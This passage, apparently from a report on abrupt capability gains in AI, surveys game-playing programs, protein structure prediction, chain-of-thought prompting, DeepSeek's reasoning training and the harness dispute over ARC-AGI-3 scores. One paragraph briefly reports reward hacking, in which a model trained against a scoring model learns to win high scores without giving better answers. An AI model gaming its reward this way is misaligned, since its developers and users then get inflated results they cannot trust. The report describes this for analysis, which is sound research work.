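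AlexNet was a small change from earlier convolutional networks but a large one from the previous year's winning program, of which it kept almost nothing. Someone who had studied only the earlier winners would have seen steady refinement of hand-designed features and no sign that a convolutional network was about to replace them.

The replacement was quick. According to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and the winner's error rate was 11.7 percent. The change took longer in a related task, which requires a program to locate every object in a picture. The 2013 winner of that task still relied on hand-designed descriptions of colour and used a network only to rescore its results. A year later almost every team used convolutional networks, and the average precision on the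 task had nearly doubled. From 2020, transformers began to replace convolutional networks in many large vision systems.

### Tree search in Go

A chess program looks several moves ahead and then uses a formula to judge the positions it reaches. This worked badly in Go because a position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead.

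Monte Carlo tree search, which two groups published in 2006, does not use the formula. The program plays the game to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. Earlier programs that used such playouts reached only a weak amateur level. The new idea was a rule for dividing the playouts among possible moves. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined. In each playout, it follows the moves that have done best so far, occasionally trying neglected ones, adds a new position at the end of the path, plays the game out from there, and updates the average results along the path. With more playouts, the tree grows and the averages become more accurate.

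This change happened quickly, according to results collected by the University of Alberta. At the 2006 Computer Olympiad, a contest between programs, the older-style GNU Go won on the full-size board, while Crazy Stone, which used tree search, won only on the small one. In 2007 two tree-search programs, MoGo and Crazy Stone, finished ahead of GNU Go on the full-size board.

Much of the benefit came later, from years of tuning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a tournament in which Crazy Stone, by 2015, was rated at 1,929 Elo points and GNU Go at 431. A gap of 230 points means the stronger player wins about 79 percent of games. The programs were still well short of professionals. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that one program needed a four-stone handicap to beat a top professional in 2012, and that another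 needed the same handicap in 2013. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost a match on even terms to a strong amateur.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two convolutional networks. The policy network learned to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions in games played on an online server. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned to predict the winner from the position alone. At each point in the tree, AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest value of

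Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c controls how much the program explores. A move that looks natural to an expert therefore gets early attention, which fades if its results are poor. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

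Silver and colleagues measured each component's contribution by removing it:

| What AlphaGo's search used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Playouts only | 1,457 |
| Playouts and value network | 2,077 |
| Policy and value networks, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Playouts and policy network | 2,416 |
| All three | 2,890 |

With playouts only, AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone, because its playouts contained less hand-written knowledge of the game. Adding only the policy network gained 959 Elo points, adding only the value network gained 620, and adding both gained 1,433, a little less than the sum of the separate gains. Adding Elo points is equivalent to multiplying the odds of winning, so the effects of the two networks almost multiplied, as those of the components do in the missing-part example. Unlike in that example, Go programs had lacked two parts.

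Both parts of AlphaGo built on earlier work, and anyone following the research on predicting moves could have anticipated one of them. Researchers had tried to predict experts' moves with convolutional networks since 2008, and by 2015 the best published network was right 44.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for AlphaGo's. Earlier networks of this kind, playing without search, won 11 percent of their games against Pachi, a good free Go program. AlphaGo's policy network won 85 percent after training by self-play.

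The value network was the greater surprise, and it depended on a change in training data. When the team trained it on complete human games, the network memorised them, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training positions.

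Compute contributed a lot to AlphaGo's strength, mostly through training. The policy network took about three weeks to train on 50 GPUs, and the value network took another week. For play, the single-machine version used 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs, and it won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. A version with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs was only 250 Elo points stronger. Extra hardware during play cannot explain most of AlphaGo's lead, although the older programs had no neural networks that could have used the GPUs.

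AlphaGo Zero then improved on AlphaGo, largely by simplifying it. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games, the playouts and all inputs except the stones on the board, and merged the two networks into one. The program started with random moves. Its search usually found better moves than the network suggested by itself, so the team trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win. The better network then improved the search, and the cycle repeated.

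After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version used 48. Most of the improvement came from changes other than giving up human data. In tests on the same set of games, a newer network design with shortcuts between layers added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the program's separate networks into one added about 600. Another version, AlphaGo Master, used the new algorithm and design but kept human games and hand-made inputs. It reached 4,858 points, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for a larger AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days.

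The simpler method still took a lot of computation to train. The three-day run generated 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds of thinking per move. At 150 moves a game, that is roughly nine years of thinking time, so DeepMind had to run many games at once to finish in three days. Strength rose smoothly throughout the run, so the jump looked abrupt only to outsiders, as it did with o1.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. VentureBeat reported that in 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6. The other 839 were draws, so the result corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, which demonstrated the method's generality, but its lead in chess was much narrower than AlphaGo's had been in Go.

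Leading Go programs have used networks with tree search ever since, but they have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs, and it won more than 97 percent of its games. Human players could learn to win the same way. Because this matters much more in war than in Go, military planners have reason to note that a very high rating against ordinary opponents gives little assurance against one who has studied the program.

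### A small network inside Stockfish

In August 2020 Stockfish's volunteer developers replaced the formula that judges positions, but kept their own search instead of adopting AlphaZero's method. The search, known as alpha-beta, explores moves and replies, and skips any line that cannot change the choice of move. Its strength comes from speed. Stockfish examined about 100 million positions a second on powerful machines, and a large neural network would have slowed it enormously.

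The old formula combined many chess concepts, such as king safety, which experts had written down and tuned over years of testing. The replacement was an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Its first layer adds up one set of weights for each piece, based on the square it occupies. When one of 30 pieces moves, the program subtracts the set for the piece's old square and adds the set for the new one, instead of adding up all 30 sets again. A capture needs one more subtraction. Lichess, a free chess site, calls this incremental updating the main innovation.

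The network still made each evaluation slower. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put the new version's speed at about half the old one's. More accurate evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 very fast games on one processor thread, and 89 points over 40,000 slower games on eight threads. Both gains are larger than AlphaZero's lead over the Stockfish of its day. The comparison is rough, because long games between strong programs produce more draws and so smaller rating gaps.

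This is the clearest small change of the four. The search, the testing system and the users' computers all stayed the same. The network that replaced one part of the engine learned from millions of positions that the earlier engine had scored by searching to a moderate depth. The computer-chess report *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19* still called the idea a "radical change to the architecture" of the most successful program in its contest, which is true of the part that changed but not of the program as a whole.

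The idea was also two years old. A Japanese programmer had introduced it for shogi in 2018, and others adapted it for chess. Chess developers had been watching AlphaZero, which needed specialised chips, while a method that ran on ordinary processors was already working in shogi.

Stockfish's developers made the network part of its default evaluation within the month, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The program used the network in fairly balanced positions and the old hand-written formula in lopsided ones, where speed mattered more than fine judgement. This hybrid ran up to 10 percent faster and gained about 20 more points. The developers removed the formula in a release of February 2024. By then they had begun to train their networks on positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's approach did eventually contribute to Stockfish through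 its training data.

### AlphaFold 2 as many changes at once

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods in CASP, a contest held every two years, on proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. CASP scores a prediction from 0 to 100 by how many of the amino acids are close to their true positions.

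Older methods of predicting a protein's structure copied the shape of a related protein if one was known. Otherwise they assembled the chain from short fragments of known structures and looked for the arrangement with the lowest estimated energy. By the 2010s, researchers were also comparing versions of a protein across related species, because positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch. AlphaFold, DeepMind's 2018 entry, used a convolutional network to estimate distances from these patterns, and a separate procedure then built a shape to fit those distances.

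AlphaFold 2, the 2020 entry, was an almost complete redesign, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021). The program first collects sequences of related proteins. It keeps one table for those sequences and one for all pairs of positions in the chain, and 48 blocks of attention layers pass information between the two. One operation compares positions in threes, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. Another network then places each amino acid in space. The program feeds the result back to the start three times to refine it, and training adjusts all the steps together.

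In 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score rose from roughly 40 in 2016 to nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. So AlphaFold 2 was the second large step in a row, after a long period of slow progress.

Compute was a minor factor, and data mattered more. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, a modest run even then. Laboratories had deposited about 170,000 structures in a public database over five decades, and cheap gene sequencing had supplied a vast number of related sequences. The team also used an early version of the program to predict shapes for about 350,000 further sequences, then trained the final version partly on the most confident predictions. Accuracy drops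 sharply where few related sequences exist.

Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that many mechanisms contributed, though most single removals lowered the score by only a few points. That fits Hanson's account of innovation, in which value comes from many small pieces. The result on the contest's scale was still abrupt because the team released all the pieces together. The system kept little of its predecessor's design, so it does not count as a small change overall, even if each piece might.

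Other groups caught up quickly once they knew what was possible. In July 2021 a university team led by David Baker published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 at the same time. DeepMind did not enter the next CASP, in 2022, but most of the leading teams built on AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, extended predictions to other molecules and replaced the part of the model that places atoms in space.

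### Celebrated methods that displaced nothing

Capsule networks are a useful contrast to the famous successes. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, who was also one of AlexNet's three inventors, introduced them in 2017 in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. Capsules addressed a weakness of convolutional networks, which tend to lose information about how the parts of an object fit together.

A capsule is a group of units whose output represents both whether something is present and its position, size and angle. Capsules that detect a nose and a mouth each predict where the face should be. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens those capsules' connections to the face capsule. On handwritten digits, the capsule network's error rate was 0.25 percent, against 0.39 percent for an ordinary network trained for comparison. On small colour photographs it was 10.6 percent, at a time when the best convolutional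 networks were below 4 percent. "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" notes that convolutional networks had done about as badly when first applied to those photographs.

That was a fair argument for patience, but the improvement never came. One explanation, which Barham and Isard, two Google engineers, gave in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), is that existing chips and software ran the capsules' unusual calculations too inefficiently for anyone to test them properly at scale. Another possibility is that the method itself was flawed. Paik and colleagues found in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (2019) that the procedure for strengthening connections often did no better than setting them uniformly or at random.

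In 2017, capsule networks had a distinguished inventor, a plausible diagnosis of what was wrong with the leading method, and good results on a small test. Much the same was true of convolutional networks before 2012. AlexNet stood out by beating strong rivals on a large, difficult test. A planner who waited for such a win would have ruled out capsule networks, but would also have had no warning of AlexNet.

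Experts on the winning side also misjudged their own methods. Before 2012, many researchers thought a deep network should first learn from unlabelled data, one layer at a time. This technique had done much to revive interest in such networks after 2006. Krizhevsky and colleagues left it out of AlexNet to keep their experiments simple, "even though we expect that it will help". Most image researchers did without it for the next several years. Learning from unlabelled data later became central to language models, in a different form, so a method that fails to displace others may still contain an idea that becomes important later.

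### What became obsolete and what carried over

| Case | Became obsolete | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Hand-designed features and the procedures for combining them | Labelled photographs, the contest, GPUs |
| Go | Hand-written rules, then playouts and records of human games | Tree search |
| Chess | The evaluation formula | Alpha-beta search, the testing system, ordinary processors |
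| Protein structure | Fragment assembly and separate prediction of contacts | Databases of structures and sequences, laboratory methods |

The new methods mostly replaced rules that people had written because programs could not learn them. AlphaGo dropped the opening book and several shortcuts that most Go programs used, and Silver and colleagues found that some of the shortcuts brought no further benefit once the policy network was in place. Programs for both games kept search because it checks a judgement against its consequences, which learning does not replace. Public tests also remained in use, and they sped up each change by making the new method's advantage hard to dispute.

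Researchers adapted quickly to the new method. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the error rate of the University of Amsterdam's team fell from 29.6 percent in 2012 to 14.3 percent in 2013, and that of Oxford's team from 27.0 to 15.2 percent. Knowledge of particular hand-designed features lost its value within a year or so, but the ability to run careful experiments on a large set of photographs remained useful. The switch was also cheap, because Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their code, the chips were on sale in shops, and nobody had to replace equipment already in service.

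The importance of existing data varied most across these cases. Records of human games became unnecessary in Go because a program can play any number of new games and the rules determine who won. The protein database kept its value because no program can establish a true structure without an experiment, and even AlphaFold 2's training on its own predictions started from laboratory results. An armed force's recordings of submarines are more like the protein database than the game records, since a simulator cannot confirm that its imitations sound like a real submarine, however many it produces.

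## Case histories: language models

AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 kept little of the systems they replaced. Language model developers have more often kept a finished model and either changed something around it or added a stage of training, which makes the size of each change easier to judge. The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that a user gives the model.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

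In 2022 a common way to prompt a language model was to show it a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put reasoning before each sample answer. In one sample, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the new one first included the steps: two cans hold six balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given eight such samples, a model wrote similar reasoning, called a chain of thought, for the new question.

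Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model examples with the reasoning written out. Eight such examples raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. The previous best was 55 percent, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its answers. PaLM matched this without the extra training, although it was also about three times as large as GPT-3.

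The gain depended heavily on scale:

| PaLM version (number of weights) | Ordinary examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 62 billion | 9.6 percent | 29.9 percent |
| 540 billion | 17.9 percent | 56.9 percent |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which made their answers worse. The gain also depended on how many steps a problem had. On single-step problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1 percent with either prompt.

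Wei and colleagues then tested why the reasoning helped, using LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5 percent with ordinary examples and 14.3 percent with reasoning. To test whether longer answers helped by giving the model more compute, they replaced the reasoning in the examples with a row of dots, and LaMDA scored 6.4 percent. To test whether the reasoning helped the model draw on relevant knowledge, they moved it after the answer, and the score was 6.1 percent. With only an equation in place of the reasoning, the score was 5.4 percent. So the model needed the intermediate steps in words and before the answer, where later steps could build on earlier ones.

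This fits the arithmetic of long chains of steps, where a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. The team read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers and judged 46 percent of the chains almost correct, apart from a slip such as a calculator error or one missing step.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left out the samples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. With a version of GPT-3, this raised the score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, from 17.7 to 78.7 percent, and the score on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. One sentence cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in its weights. This is an overhang of knowledge. Using it took very little effort, though Davidson and colleagues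 estimated that it required roughly ten times as much compute per answer.

Not all the gains were real. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But the ordinary prompt scored 54.3 percent when Kojima and colleagues reworded its request for the final answer. The first score was probably low because the model gave answers in the wrong form. The same rewording hardly changed the arithmetic results, so those gains are much more believable. On another set of common-sense questions, reasoning step by step lowered the score slightly.

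Reasoning models now write out their steps unprompted, so a prompt asking them to do so should add little. The prompt became obsolete within about three years, and developers now train models to do what it elicited. A comparison of two recent models will not show the 39-point gain seen with PaLM, because both already reason in this way.

### Reasoning training in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. About four months after o1's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest demonstration is a research model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing that model examples of good reasoning.

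Each training step uses 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and programming. The model writes 16 answers to each question, giving its reasoning first and then its final answer in a marked place. A program checks mathematical results against known solutions and runs code against a set of tests. The model earns rewards for correct answers and for following the required layout, but its reasoning is not graded.

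The training software compares each answer with the other answers to the same question by calculating

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that all 16 have the right layout, and that a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets +3.9. The software then adjusts the weights to make the text of high-valued answers more probable and the text of low-valued answers less so, with limits on how far the model can move at once. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each question. The group's average replaces that network and saves compute.

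The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, because no answer is then better than the others. Training on a problem this way therefore helps only if the model can already solve it occasionally. If the model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, a group of 16 has about a 28 percent chance of containing a correct answer to reinforce.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. Answers grew longer throughout training, to hundreds or thousands of words and symbols, as the model began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" when reconsidering its work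 rose suddenly.

Another jump came in the middle of the run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both rose sharply, though the change involved no new idea. The old limit had been holding the model back, as a single weak component can hold back a whole system.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so it was not usable as a product. For DeepSeek-R1, the public version, the company collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and alternated ordinary training with further reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate.

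For requests with no checkable answer, DeepSeek needed a second model to score the responses, which worked less well. A model trained this way can learn to earn high scores without giving better responses, a failure called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these scores for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. This suggests that a scoring model can reliably replace an automatic checker for only a short time during training.

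### How large the gain from reasoning was

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9.

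They repeated the exercise with two mathematics tests, other OpenAI models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate near 10. A gain of that size is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests, and the training stage that produced it probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

The range is so wide partly because the S-curve flattens near the top. Suppose ten times the compute raises a score from 50 to 73 percent. On that curve, going from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1.6 times the compute, while going from 90 to 95 percent takes about 5.6 times. A small error in a score near the top therefore causes a large error in the gain.

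The analysis has other weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges. It has few data points, and some models may have been trained on the test questions. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which model each reasoning model was built on. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The later GPT models also had better pre-training methods, and the fitted curve probably attributes their effect to compute, which overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning.

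Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly separates the effect of training from that of test-time compute, because users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning on or off. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, the improvement with extended reasoning off comes from training, and the further improvement with it on comes from longer thinking. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

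The philosopher Toby Ord objects that this flatters the training. Even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers two to three times as long as its predecessor's. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers, drew a line through them, and measured how far the older model fell below the line at its own length. That distance is the gain at equal cost per answer, in percentage points:

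| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

By this estimate, longer answers account for between 63 and 92 percent of the improvement. They can be up to 30 times as long, and the user pays for them at every use, whereas the developer pays for training once. Ord notes that his straight line cannot hold all the way to 100 percent, but he finds that a curve would still attribute most of the improvement to longer answers.

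Ord is right about the cost, but his figures don't show that the training mattered little. By his own account, the training taught the model to make productive use of such long answers. Without it, making answers 30 times as long might have improved performance much less. The two contributions multiply, so any division of the credit between them is partly a matter of convention.

More seriously, the compute-equivalent gain counts only training and leaves out the cost per answer. By a common rule of thumb, a model trained with ten times the compute would have about three times as many weights, so each word would cost about three times as much. A reasoning model that writes 30 times as many words costs about ten times as much per answer as that larger model. It is still the better buy for a few hard questions, such as checking a plan for errors, but may not be for a constant stream of easy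 ones, such as sorting radio messages.

Reasoning models scored more than 5 points higher on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but about a tenth showed no gain, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken and one on creative fiction. Difficulty with images cannot fully explain this, because reasoning models did better on a different visual test. Epoch AI concludes that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark. Benchmarks also favour questions with definite answers, which suit this kind of training, so the share of real work that benefits could be smaller than the share of benchmarks.

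### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The tests used the same weights but different harnesses.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. Earlier in 2026, the leading models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

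Five days later, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness explained much of its models' poor results. It said that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them (a method called compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

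The news site The Decoder compared this 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5 played a different, semi-private set of games, on which Sol had scored 7.8 percent with the official harness.

For Astra, ARC Prize ran both arrangements on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the two features that OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort:

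| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 percent, $49,791 | 96.7 percent, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 percent, $38,166 | 98.0 percent, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 percent, $48,090 | 98.4 percent, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 percent, $40,705 | 99.9 percent, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent, $37,317 | 98.4 percent, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 percent, $26,098 | 98.6 percent, $17,332 |

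Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's results with the Standard harness but barely affected them with the other. Astra did far better with a good memory and reasoning effort set to none than with a poor memory and maximum reasoning effort. The better harness was also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) with the better one.

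OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which score matters. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score and describes it as the benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI had argued earlier that evaluations should use the settings customers use. ARC Prize replied that only a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It called Astra's result a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

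According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, had already ruled out in July any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. Astra's higher score meets that standard.

Many reports, however, unfairly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site had done the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a very large jump.

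Crediting the new model with those 55 points and the harness with the remaining 37 depends on changing the model first. The same two harness features had already added 25 points to Sol on the public games, so changing the harness first would divide the credit differently. Retaining reasoning and summarising old messages is a small change by any definition, whereas OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

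A buyer can use the lower score to compare models on equal terms. The higher score shows what a model can do with software that suits it, and anyone can use the features involved through OpenAI's programming interface. An armed force that judged a rival's model by its score in a generic harness could badly underestimate it, because the rival could switch to better-suited software in an afternoon.

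### Very small recursive networks

In 2025 a few researchers obtained surprising results on older ARC puzzles with networks thousands of times smaller than a language model. In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The original set, ARC-AGI-1, was followed by the harder ARC-AGI-2.

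*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a system with 27 million weights that learned from about 1,000 examples. Two small networks run in loops, one updating more often than the other, in imitation of fast and slow processes in the brain. The system solved 40.3 percent of ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports scores on the same benchmark of 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting and 53 percent for o3 at medium. The developers of the smaller system credited its result to the hierarchy of fast and slow processing.

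They were probably wrong about that. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two networks with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million weights, and the score rose to about 45 percent. The new model solved 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2, while the best language models tested in May 2025 had solved 3 percent.

The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers as working memory. It updates the memory several times, using the question, the draft and the memory's current contents, and then revises the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and each pass can correct errors left by the last. The network gets its power from reusing a few weights many times, so it has little capacity to memorise its small training set.

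ARC Prize also investigated the hierarchical model's "hidden drivers" in an article cited by *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025). According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses suggest that most of the gain may have come from recurrence, the repeated use of the network, rather than from the hierarchy. The simpler model's success also supports this, although that model changed several features at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them. The episode is a good reason to distrust inventors' explanations of their own results. A military laboratory that copied only the brain-like hierarchy might have missed the source of most of the gain.

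Researchers kept developing the idea. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) used a different kind of layer, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) followed in May. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes an even smaller system, CompressARC, which solved 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 with 76,000 weights. But these networks did not replace general-purpose language models. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and it could also write a letter or a program, which a network trained on grids cannot do.

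### Breadth, running cost and speed of copying

Reasoning training had the broadest effect of these changes. Chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with multi-step problems, and better memory in the harness helps mainly with long tasks that depend on earlier discoveries. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over to a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on it at launch, the same as its predecessor, although the firm soon rebuilt the index with harder tasks.

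Changes in method can raise or lower running costs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports one of the most expensive results, in which an early version of o3 made 1,024 attempts at each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and scored 87.5 percent, at an estimated $4,560 a puzzle. At a setting that used 172 times less compute, each puzzle cost $26. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that a later harness, in which a language model writes and reuses small programs, scored 77.1 percent for about $2.56 a puzzle. The first demonstration of an ability is therefore a poor guide to what it will cost a year or two later, though it is better evidence that the ability is possible.

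All these changes spread fast. Anyone with access to a large model could use a new prompt the day they read about it. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1's general approach, then released R1 and smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Other developers could build on these models without repeating the reinforcement learning.

Harnesses spread even faster because nobody has to train a model. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code, in a harness similar to an earlier one. By the end of July, five weeks before Astra's launch, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed an outside team's harness with a perfect score on the public games for $2,986. But anyone can study the public games while building a harness, so this result is weaker evidence of general ability than a score on the semi-private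 games.

Rival companies soon matched Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists an ARC-AGI-3 score of 97.46 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, less than six weeks after Astra's launch, and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent on November 17. If these scores come from harnesses like the Provider Adapter, they reflect the spread of better memory as well as better models.

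Smaller and cheaper models still lagged on ARC-AGI-3. In October a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Within two years of o1, the ability to reason about a puzzle on a page had become common, but the ability to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it was still largely confined to the most capable models. A force that must run models on its own hardware could therefore wait much longer for a new ability than the headlines suggest.

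## Controlled experiments on which changes mattered

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of design, training data and compute, which usually change together from one commercial model to the next. Most disputes about the results concern whether findings from small models hold for large ones.

### How ablations and scaling experiments work

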